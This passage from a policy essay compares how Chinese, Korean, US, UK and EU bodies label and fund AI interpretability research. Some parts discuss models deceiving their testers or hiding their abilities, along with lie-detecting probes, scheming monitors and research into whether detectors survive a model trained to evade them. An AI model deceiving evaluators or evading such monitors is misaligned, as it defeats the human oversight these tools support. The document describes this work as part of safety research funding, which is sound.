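At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2025 projects would cost about $7 million to $8 million and the 2026 projects about $3 million to $4 million, spread over three or four years. DARPA budgeted $17.4 million for explainable AI in fiscal year 2018 alone. The comparison is rough because research costs differ between the countries and the Chinese figures exclude indirect costs. Still, the amounts are modest for a programme meant to support national leadership, and they fell by about half in a year.

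Some of the money is for studying how networks learn. In 2025 NSFC asked for research on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones, and on loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error during training. It also wanted to know how large models reason in several steps and learn from examples in a prompt. In 2026 one of the larger projects is to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's error falls as the model grows. A simple scaling law has the form

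L = k × N^(−α)

where L is the error, N is the number of weights, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.07, a network ten times larger has 10^(−0.07), or about 85 per cent, of the original error. NSFC wants to know what produces this regularity and when it breaks down, and it requires tests on models with at least a billion weights.

An answer would help a developer plan a training run, but it would not help someone who was refused a loan, and could not reveal whether a particular model was deceiving its testers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually study what one trained network has learned, whereas this project is about why networks learn as they do. The two questions overlap in places. For example, the project also covers why training leads some networks to memorise and others to reason, which is relevant to whether a model has learned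 a sound rule or an accidental pattern in its data.

Other projects aim to explain something other than the network. One direction for 2025 combines deep learning with physical models to work out the steps of complex chemical reactions, including what happens at surfaces. A chemist would read the explanation to learn about the reaction. By contrast, a direction on rare diseases is to build an explainable model that supports diagnosis. A doctor would probably read its explanations to decide whether to rely on the output, so that work belongs under trustworthiness.

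The plan also funds a good deal of AI research that has little to do with explanation. Directions for 2026 include designing a stellarator, a type of fusion reactor; building a pathology model from the records of at least 500,000 patients; and developing at least three prototype aerospace engines. Only one of the 11 directions for 2026, on scientific imaging, uses the word "explainable" in its description. In 2025, four of the 17 used that word or a close relative such as "interpretable". A direction can involve explanation without using the word, as the work on scaling laws does, but the plan's title is a poor guide to how much explanation research it funds.

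### Testing the plan against the four labels

The five questions that separate the labels have unfamiliar answers in NSFC's case. Explanations are mainly for other scientists. NSFC worries that current methods are weak and poorly understood, not that an operator will misuse one or a model will deceive its testers. It funds the work as a basic-research foundation, and success means a theory that holds in experiments or a method that outperforms existing ones. Nearly any approach qualifies, including pure mathematics.

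The aerospace engine direction does not make the whole NSFC plan a defence programme, because it is one of 11 directions. Defence capability is the most plausible of the four alternatives, since aerospace engines have military uses. But NSFC asks the engine researchers to show that their methods are general and effective in engineering, and does not specify who would use the engines.

"Safety research" describes NSFC's explainability plan no better. NSFC has not given the plan that label, though it uses the label elsewhere. *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), a separate NSFC call on data science and AI, lists a reliable and controllable framework for AI governance and safety as one of its three subjects.

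### Poor explainability as a safety risk

Another Chinese body, TC260, does connect explainability with safety. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under China's internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists "risks of explainability" first among the risks from models and algorithms. The committee reasons that deep learning's internal workings are complex, so people cannot predict outputs or trace their origins. This makes it hard to correct faults quickly or find out who is accountable for them.

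As a remedy, TC260 wants clear explanations of an AI system's internal structure, reasoning and outputs that accurately reflect how the system produced its results. This standard combines NIST's conditions of meaning and accuracy, and nobody can yet fully meet it for a large language model. The committee also calls for research on explainability that draws on machine-learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. NSFC was already funding explainability research based on machine-learning theory, under a plan at least two years older than the framework, so the framework cannot have prompted that plan.

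The table at the end of the framework matches each risk with countermeasures. TC260 prescribes better explainability for two risks: poor explainability itself, and unreliable output, such as a model presenting falsehoods as facts. For the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable, it instead prescribes emergency controls in key sectors. AISI wants interpretability mainly for this last kind of risk. Emergency controls work only if someone sees a reason to use them, and people would not see one if a model hid its abilities well.

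The framework's title is therefore misleading for a reader who has AISI in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and TC260 applies it to everything from stolen data to job discrimination. TC260 wants explanations in order to correct faults and establish responsibility, which are mostly the same reasons found in the trustworthiness lists. The framework also includes something resembling a compliance duty, which is that companies providing AI services should prepare "explanatory plans" for decisions with a significant impact. But the framework is guidance, and a person affected by such a decision cannot use it to demand an explanation.

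TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, describes a new category for wider social and environmental risks and five severity levels. Explainability is still among the technical measures, along with watermarks and kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

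The new version gives more attention to loss of control, but it does not appear to give interpretability a larger role in preventing it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. The countermeasures they describe are circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft list of the standards it needed four months after the first version, and some standards for labelling AI-generated content are already in force. A standard for explanations would be harder to write, because an inspector can check whether a video carries a label but would need an agreed test to decide whether an explanation matches a network's computation.

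### South Korea's research centre and its AI law

South Korea began funding explainable AI in 2017, the same year as DARPA's programme. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology to host a research centre led by the computer scientist Jaesik Choi. Until 2021, its budget totalled about 15 billion won (roughly $13 million). This was about $3 million a year, less than a fifth of the DARPA programme's 2018 budget.

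The centre's researchers were to develop machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions, mainly for use in medicine and finance. A civilian ministry funded the project, and the explanations were meant for people such as doctors and bank staff who had to decide whether to rely on an output. The project thus fits the trustworthiness label, although it covered the same subject as DARPA's programme over the same period.

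South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has "trustworthiness" in its full title and imposes legal duties. Under Article 34, a company that offers "high-impact" AI, such as a system for screening loan applicants, must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result and the main criteria behind it, and for giving an overview of its training data. Article 3 adds the principle that people significantly affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind the AI's final result. This principle is more general than Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which also uses the words "clear and meaningful" but gives affected people a right they can exercise against the deployer.

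Both Korean provisions apply only as far as an explanation is technically feasible. A bank with an opaque network could argue that it cannot state the main criteria for a refusal. That argument would weaken if researchers found a reliable way to identify those criteria, so public research could extend what the law requires without a change to its wording. The limit also gives companies a reason to put little effort into finding such a method themselves. How much this matters will depend on whether regulators judge feasibility by what one company can do or by what the best available methods can do.

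### Two international documents on AI safety

Governments also support documents in which researchers from several countries agree on the state of the field. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025, with participants from China and the United States. It divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy and secure systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Interpretability could contribute to all three, since researchers might use the same probe to test a model before release, check the effects of training and monitor the model in use.

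In this document, "trustworthy" describes a system that behaves as it should, whether or not its users understand it, which differs from the word's meaning in NIST's list. The 2026 edition connects interpretability with evaluations of alignment. In effect, this classifies interpretability as safety research without using that label. The group behind the document includes researchers in countries whose own programmes use other labels.

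The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence for governments and does not recommend policies. Thirty countries, including China, nominated advisers for its first full edition in January 2025, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. That edition described interpretability research as still at an early stage despite recent progress. The 2026 edition's definition concerns a model's inner workings, so a Korean bank's list of lending criteria would count only if someone had examined the model to obtain it, and NSFC's explanations of chemical reactions would not count.

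### Basic science as a fifth label

The existing labels cover most of these cases. South Korea funded research for trustworthiness and then legislated for compliance, TC260's guidance mostly follows the trustworthiness lists, and the two international documents classify interpretability as safety research. NSFC's work on how networks learn is the exception. If there were no military missions, dangerous models or legal duties to explain, NSFC would still want to know why scaling laws hold, while AISI would have little reason to pay for a deception probe.

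Interpretability research can be classified as basic science only when the explanation is itself the scientific result, whether it concerns a neural network or something the network has learned about nature. Without this limit, the label could cover anything a science foundation funds, including fusion reactors and aerospace engines. NSFC's stated wish to win an international competition is weak evidence against the label, because governments have often paid for basic research in the hope of national advantage.

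Of the four large projects planned for 2026, the one on network dynamics clearly qualifies under that rule. It would receive 3 to 5 million yuan out of a total of 22 to 30 million. Some smaller projects may also qualify, but the pathology model and the engines do not. The search for new scientific concepts inside models, which the American defence agency DARPA suggests in its AI Forge programme, also qualifies as basic science, even though a defence agency is asking for it.

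## Whether the label changes which research is funded

The same laboratory technique can appear in a defence programme, a safety fund and a basic-science plan. The label matters to researchers only if it changes which projects a funder will support. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. The label determines who has to understand the system.
2. That person's needs determine what counts as success.
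3. The measure of success determines which methods the funder pays for.

If the label affects which research is funded, a government that moved interpretability from one label to another would get different research for the same money. Otherwise, researchers can reword their applications and propose the same projects.

### From the label to the method

A label often determines who the research is for. In its XAI solicitation, DARPA targeted end users and was interested in topics such as personalisation only for how they helped explain a model to those users. AISI, by contrast, wants lie detectors for the people who test models.

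But a programme's label only loosely predicts the research it funds. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also backs AISI's Alignment Project, runs an interpretability programme. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* justifies the programme on grounds of trustworthiness, because people find it difficult to validate the reasoning behind a model's output. NIST would expect the explanations to go to users. In this programme, however, blue teams compete against red teams and have to find deceptive behaviour they did not know about in advance, which is similar to AISI's auditing game, although AISI uses a different label.

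The link between audience and success is stronger. Suppose a university team proposes a probe that detects when a language model states something it internally represents as false. The team tests the probe on 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true, 50 are mistakes that the model represents as true, and 50 are lies that it represents as false. The probe flags 45 of the lies, 18 of the true statements and 1 of the mistakes.

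An evaluator looking for deception would be pleased that the probe caught 90 per cent of the lies. An intelligence analyst wants to avoid every false statement, whatever its cause, and the probe found only 46 of the 100 false statements. If the developer then releases a new model and the probe catches only 20 of its 50 lies, the evaluator can no longer rely on her method, but an analyst who still uses the old model notices no difference.

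The weakest step in the argument is from how a funder measures success to which methods researchers choose. DARPA judged the XAI teams partly by how well users performed, but it let them propose "something completely different" from its own suggestions. Two of the teams chose forerunners of techniques that safety researchers now use.

Funders concerned about the same risk can pay for different methods. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project by Apollo Research to build "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. AISI is concerned about similar behaviour, but on its interpretability page it asks for detectors that use a model's internals.

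Sometimes the funder chooses the method, as DARPA does in CLARA, its programme on combining machine learning with automated reasoning. A probe on an ordinary language model would hardly fit CLARA, but it could fit AI Forge, which DARPA also leads. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA thinks systems built mainly on machine learning offer weak assurance. Since both programmes are about defence, the difference in what fits them comes from a technical judgement.

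### One probe under five sets of rules

The probe alone would have been an incomplete proposal for XAI, because DARPA also required an interface for end users. The probe associates a meaning with a model's internal features, which DARPA had suggested as one approach, but a warning beside a sentence does not explain why the model wrote it. The team would have had to design a screen for analysts, specify which decisions it would support, and show that analysts rejected more false statements without also rejecting more true ones.

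The probe fits better in AI Forge's challenge on causal interpretability, but detection alone would not be enough, because DARPA wants causal claims. To support one, the team could alter the signal the probe reads and see whether the model stops making the false statement. The team could instead submit the work under AI control, where DARPA wants tests for deception and automated tools that correct an agent while it runs. It would have to choose between the two because of the one-abstract rule.

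The Alignment Project is the closest match, because UK AISI names lie detection as a problem and recommends earlier papers on linear probes. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usable results, and a team and budget that are likely to deliver. An innovative project should go beyond incremental improvements, so given those earlier papers, another probe that works on current models might not qualify. The team would do better to study whether a detector still works after developers train a model against it, or on a more capable model.

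UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general. In six months, a team could build a detector on an old model and test it on a newer one that is already available, but it would not have time to wait for the next generation of models.

Horizon Europe's 2024 call on "explainable and robust AI" looks suitable from its title. The programme's standard rules normally require a research project to include at least three organisations from different countries, so the university would need partners. Reviewers score a project's excellence, its likely impact and the plan for carrying it out. The university could address both explainability and robustness by showing that the probe keeps working on new topics and languages.

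Article 13 of the EU AI Act imposes a legal duty and provides no funding, but a company might adopt the finished probe to help meet that duty. A hiring tool that produces only a score makes no statement for the probe to check. If a language model also writes reasons for the score, the probe could show a recruiter that the model represents one of them as false. It could not show whether a true reason influenced the score. For example, an applicant may have the two-year employment gap that the model cites, but the model may have marked him down for something else.

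| Scheme | Would the probe qualify? | What would the team or company have to show? |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | Only with an interface for users | Analysts make better decisions with the warnings than without them |
| AI Forge | Yes, if a US university or military academy leads the team | The signal helps cause the false statements, and this holds under stress |
| Alignment Project | Yes, if it addresses an open problem | The detector resists evasion or works on more capable models |
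| Horizon Europe, 2024 | Probably, with partners in other countries | The method is sound, robust and useful outside the laboratory |
| Article 13 | It is optional, and useful only if the system makes statements | Users can interpret the output, and the instructions give the probe's error rates |

All four funders might therefore have funded the same probe but different experiments with it. An XAI team would have spent part of its money on interface designers and volunteers. An AI Forge team would spend more on altering the model's internals, and an Alignment Project team would spend more on training models to evade the detector.

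### The same proposal in different words

The label may have little effect on which research is funded if researchers decide what to study first and then describe it in each funder's vocabulary. The application forms make this easy. In the first stage of the Alignment Project, UK AISI asked applicants to write a problem statement of up to 500 words and choose the research area that fitted best, so a team with an existing proposal could write a new statement in an afternoon.

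Some applicants may have planned to reuse whole applications. UK AISI's list of questions includes whether people it had turned down for two of its other grant schemes could use their previous application.

Observers also swap one label for another. When DARPA invited universities to join AI Forge, someone shared the invitation letter on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. The post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, presents the programme as a crucial step in getting "alignment research" into government and military use, but the letter itself, from the programme manager Matthew Marge, does not contain the word "alignment". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* says the British fund came a week after the White House had called for "similar funding". The White House had asked for interpretability, control and robustness.

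Grant recipients do the same. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced two Alignment Project grants and described them as work on the "trustworthiness and security" of advanced AI. One funds Bei Jiang's statistics project on rare failures, so that project now has three of the labels.

This is good evidence that people describe the same research in several ways, but weaker evidence that the research itself stays the same, because announcements are written for the public and seldom describe the experiments.

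Some universities, at least, work with more than one funder. Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Dallas led XAI teams, and GovSignals lists all four as members of the AI Forge forum. Yale and MIT, whose economists share an Alignment Project award, are also members. The University of Maryland leads the institute for trustworthy AI that NSF and NIST fund, and one of its computer scientists, Soheil Feizi, has joined a project with defence funding. But the forum has 129 members, so some overlap was likely, and a large university has many groups that never work together.

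Funding acknowledgements in research papers would make a better test. Someone could find groups funded by both DARPA and AISI and compare the experiments they ran for each. The methods and tests should both be similar if the sceptic is right, but at least the tests should differ if the label matters. Grant counts can't yet replace such a study, because AISI's announcement does not sort its 60 awards by method and AI Forge has announced no awards. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that nearly 130 universities answered, asked each to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest. Those rankings would at least show the demand for interpretability funding.

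Other evidence suggests that the label does affect which research is funded. Applicants cannot meet some conditions by rewording a proposal, such as AI Forge's limits on nationality or the XAI programme's requirement for user studies. A safety fund would have had little reason to pay for most of those studies. AISI also influences the substance of proposals. It gave each shortlisted team an adviser, called a research sponsor, for about four weeks, and reports that the teams used this time to improve their plans, their budgets and their explanations of how the work would make a difference.

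The label seems to change the tests that funders require, but not the techniques they fund. A team can propose the same probe to several funders, but each will want different evidence that it works.

### Comparing the money

The published sums cover different periods and kinds of work. The table shows them in US dollars per year, converted at $1.35 to the pound and 7.2 yuan to the dollar, without adjusting for inflation.

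| Programme | Published sum | Approximate amount per year | Share for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI, fiscal years 2018 to 2020 | $62 million, including one year's request | $21 million | All for explainable AI, including interfaces and user studies |
| AI Forge | $40 million, period not stated | $40 million over one year, or $13 million over three | One of three subjects; no published split |
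| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | $18 million, if spent over two years | Not published |
| NSF and NIST's institute for trustworthy AI | $20 million | $4 million, if spent over five years | Not published |
| NSFC's 2025 call | 48 to 60 million yuan | $2 million to $3 million | A minority of the research directions |
| South Korea's research centre | 15 billion won | $3 million | All for explainable AI |

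XAI's yearly budget is the largest in the table unless AI Forge spends its $40 million in less than two years. Governments may still spend as much on interpretability now as they did in 2018, or more, because current work is spread across wider programmes. The table also leaves out AISI's own staff, ordinary university grants and secret research.

The Alignment Project's total includes private money. NSFC's figure covers a single call, and money from earlier calls was probably still being spent. Any figure for the interpretability share of AI Forge or the Alignment Project would be a guess, because awards are missing or unsorted.

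Defence agencies also pay for related work outside these programmes. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the project that Feizi joined, which combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. The project will receive $7.5 million over five years, of which up to $1.4 million will go to Maryland. Feizi hopes that the work will help AI explain how it reaches its conclusions. A count of interpretability grants might include the project for that reason, or exclude it because the team will design new systems rather than examine existing ones.

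Private funders publish even less information for estimating a total. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a notice of Schmidt Sciences' call, offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years but gives no overall budget. The Frontier Model Forum reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, an average of at least $450,000 each. Those grants came from calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, none specifically about interpretability.

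The largest unknown in total interpretability spending is what AI companies spend on their own teams, which they don't usually publish. If one company employed 40 interpretability researchers at a full annual cost of $1 million each, including computing, it would spend $40 million a year, as much as the whole published figure for AI Forge. An estimate of the total that leaves out companies could therefore be far too low, but including them makes it depend heavily on assumptions about staff and computing.

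A grant's terms may affect the research as much as its size does. DARPA first suggested $750,000 to $3 million or more for an AI Forge project. The top of that range was at least twice the eventual cap, but DARPA never proposed funding a project for longer than a year. With so little time, a university team would be safer improving a probe that already works than trying a new method.

### Alignment or the science of deep learning

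Researchers also disagree about what kind of work interpretability is. AISI's fund places it within alignment, as does the LessWrong post about AI Forge. Others see themselves as building a general science of AI. Feizi says his defence project aims to provide a mathematical foundation for systems that learn from data and reason with structured knowledge. NSFC's projects on how networks learn are closer still to a science of deep learning.

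One Alignment Project award fits both views. It funds work by Silverstein and Ganguli at Stanford on a more predictable optimiser, the part of a training procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The optimiser should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer models. AISI says the team will also test whether changing one part of the network makes training faster and improves performance, which even a company with no interest in safety would want.

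If this research is classed as alignment, a public funder should judge it by whether it makes future models safer, and should fund work that companies would neglect. AISI's Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme, already applies a version of this rule by asking applicants for research that would not happen without the grant. A study of how lie detectors fail might meet that condition, but work on a faster optimiser might not. The funder would also have to consider whether a discovery could speed up the development of dangerous models more than it helped to control them.

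If governments classify interpretability research as general science, the ordinary research councils could fund it on scientific merit, with longer grants and no requirement that researchers promise a safer model. The councils would support theories that may take a decade to become useful and might never produce a detector that an evaluator could use. The case for public money would then be the usual one for basic research, that everybody can use the results and no single company would gain enough from them to pay for the work.

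Governments give reasons for funding this research that seem to conflict. The British government, as Transformer reports, argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. If so, AI companies have a strong commercial reason to pay for the research themselves. DARPA justifies AI Forge partly on the grounds that the problems it has chosen bring no immediate commercial payoff. Both claims can be true if the benefits are large but shared, because each company would then prefer that a rival pay for the research. DARPA calls the work it wants "pre-competitive", which fits this explanation, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all joined the Alignment Project.

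The choice of view also affects who reviews an application. A panel of alignment researchers would probably ask whether the lie detector still works on a model trained to evade it. Machine-learning theorists might ask why networks represent falsehood in a form that a simple probe can read, and whether all networks do. The university team could have a good answer for only one panel.
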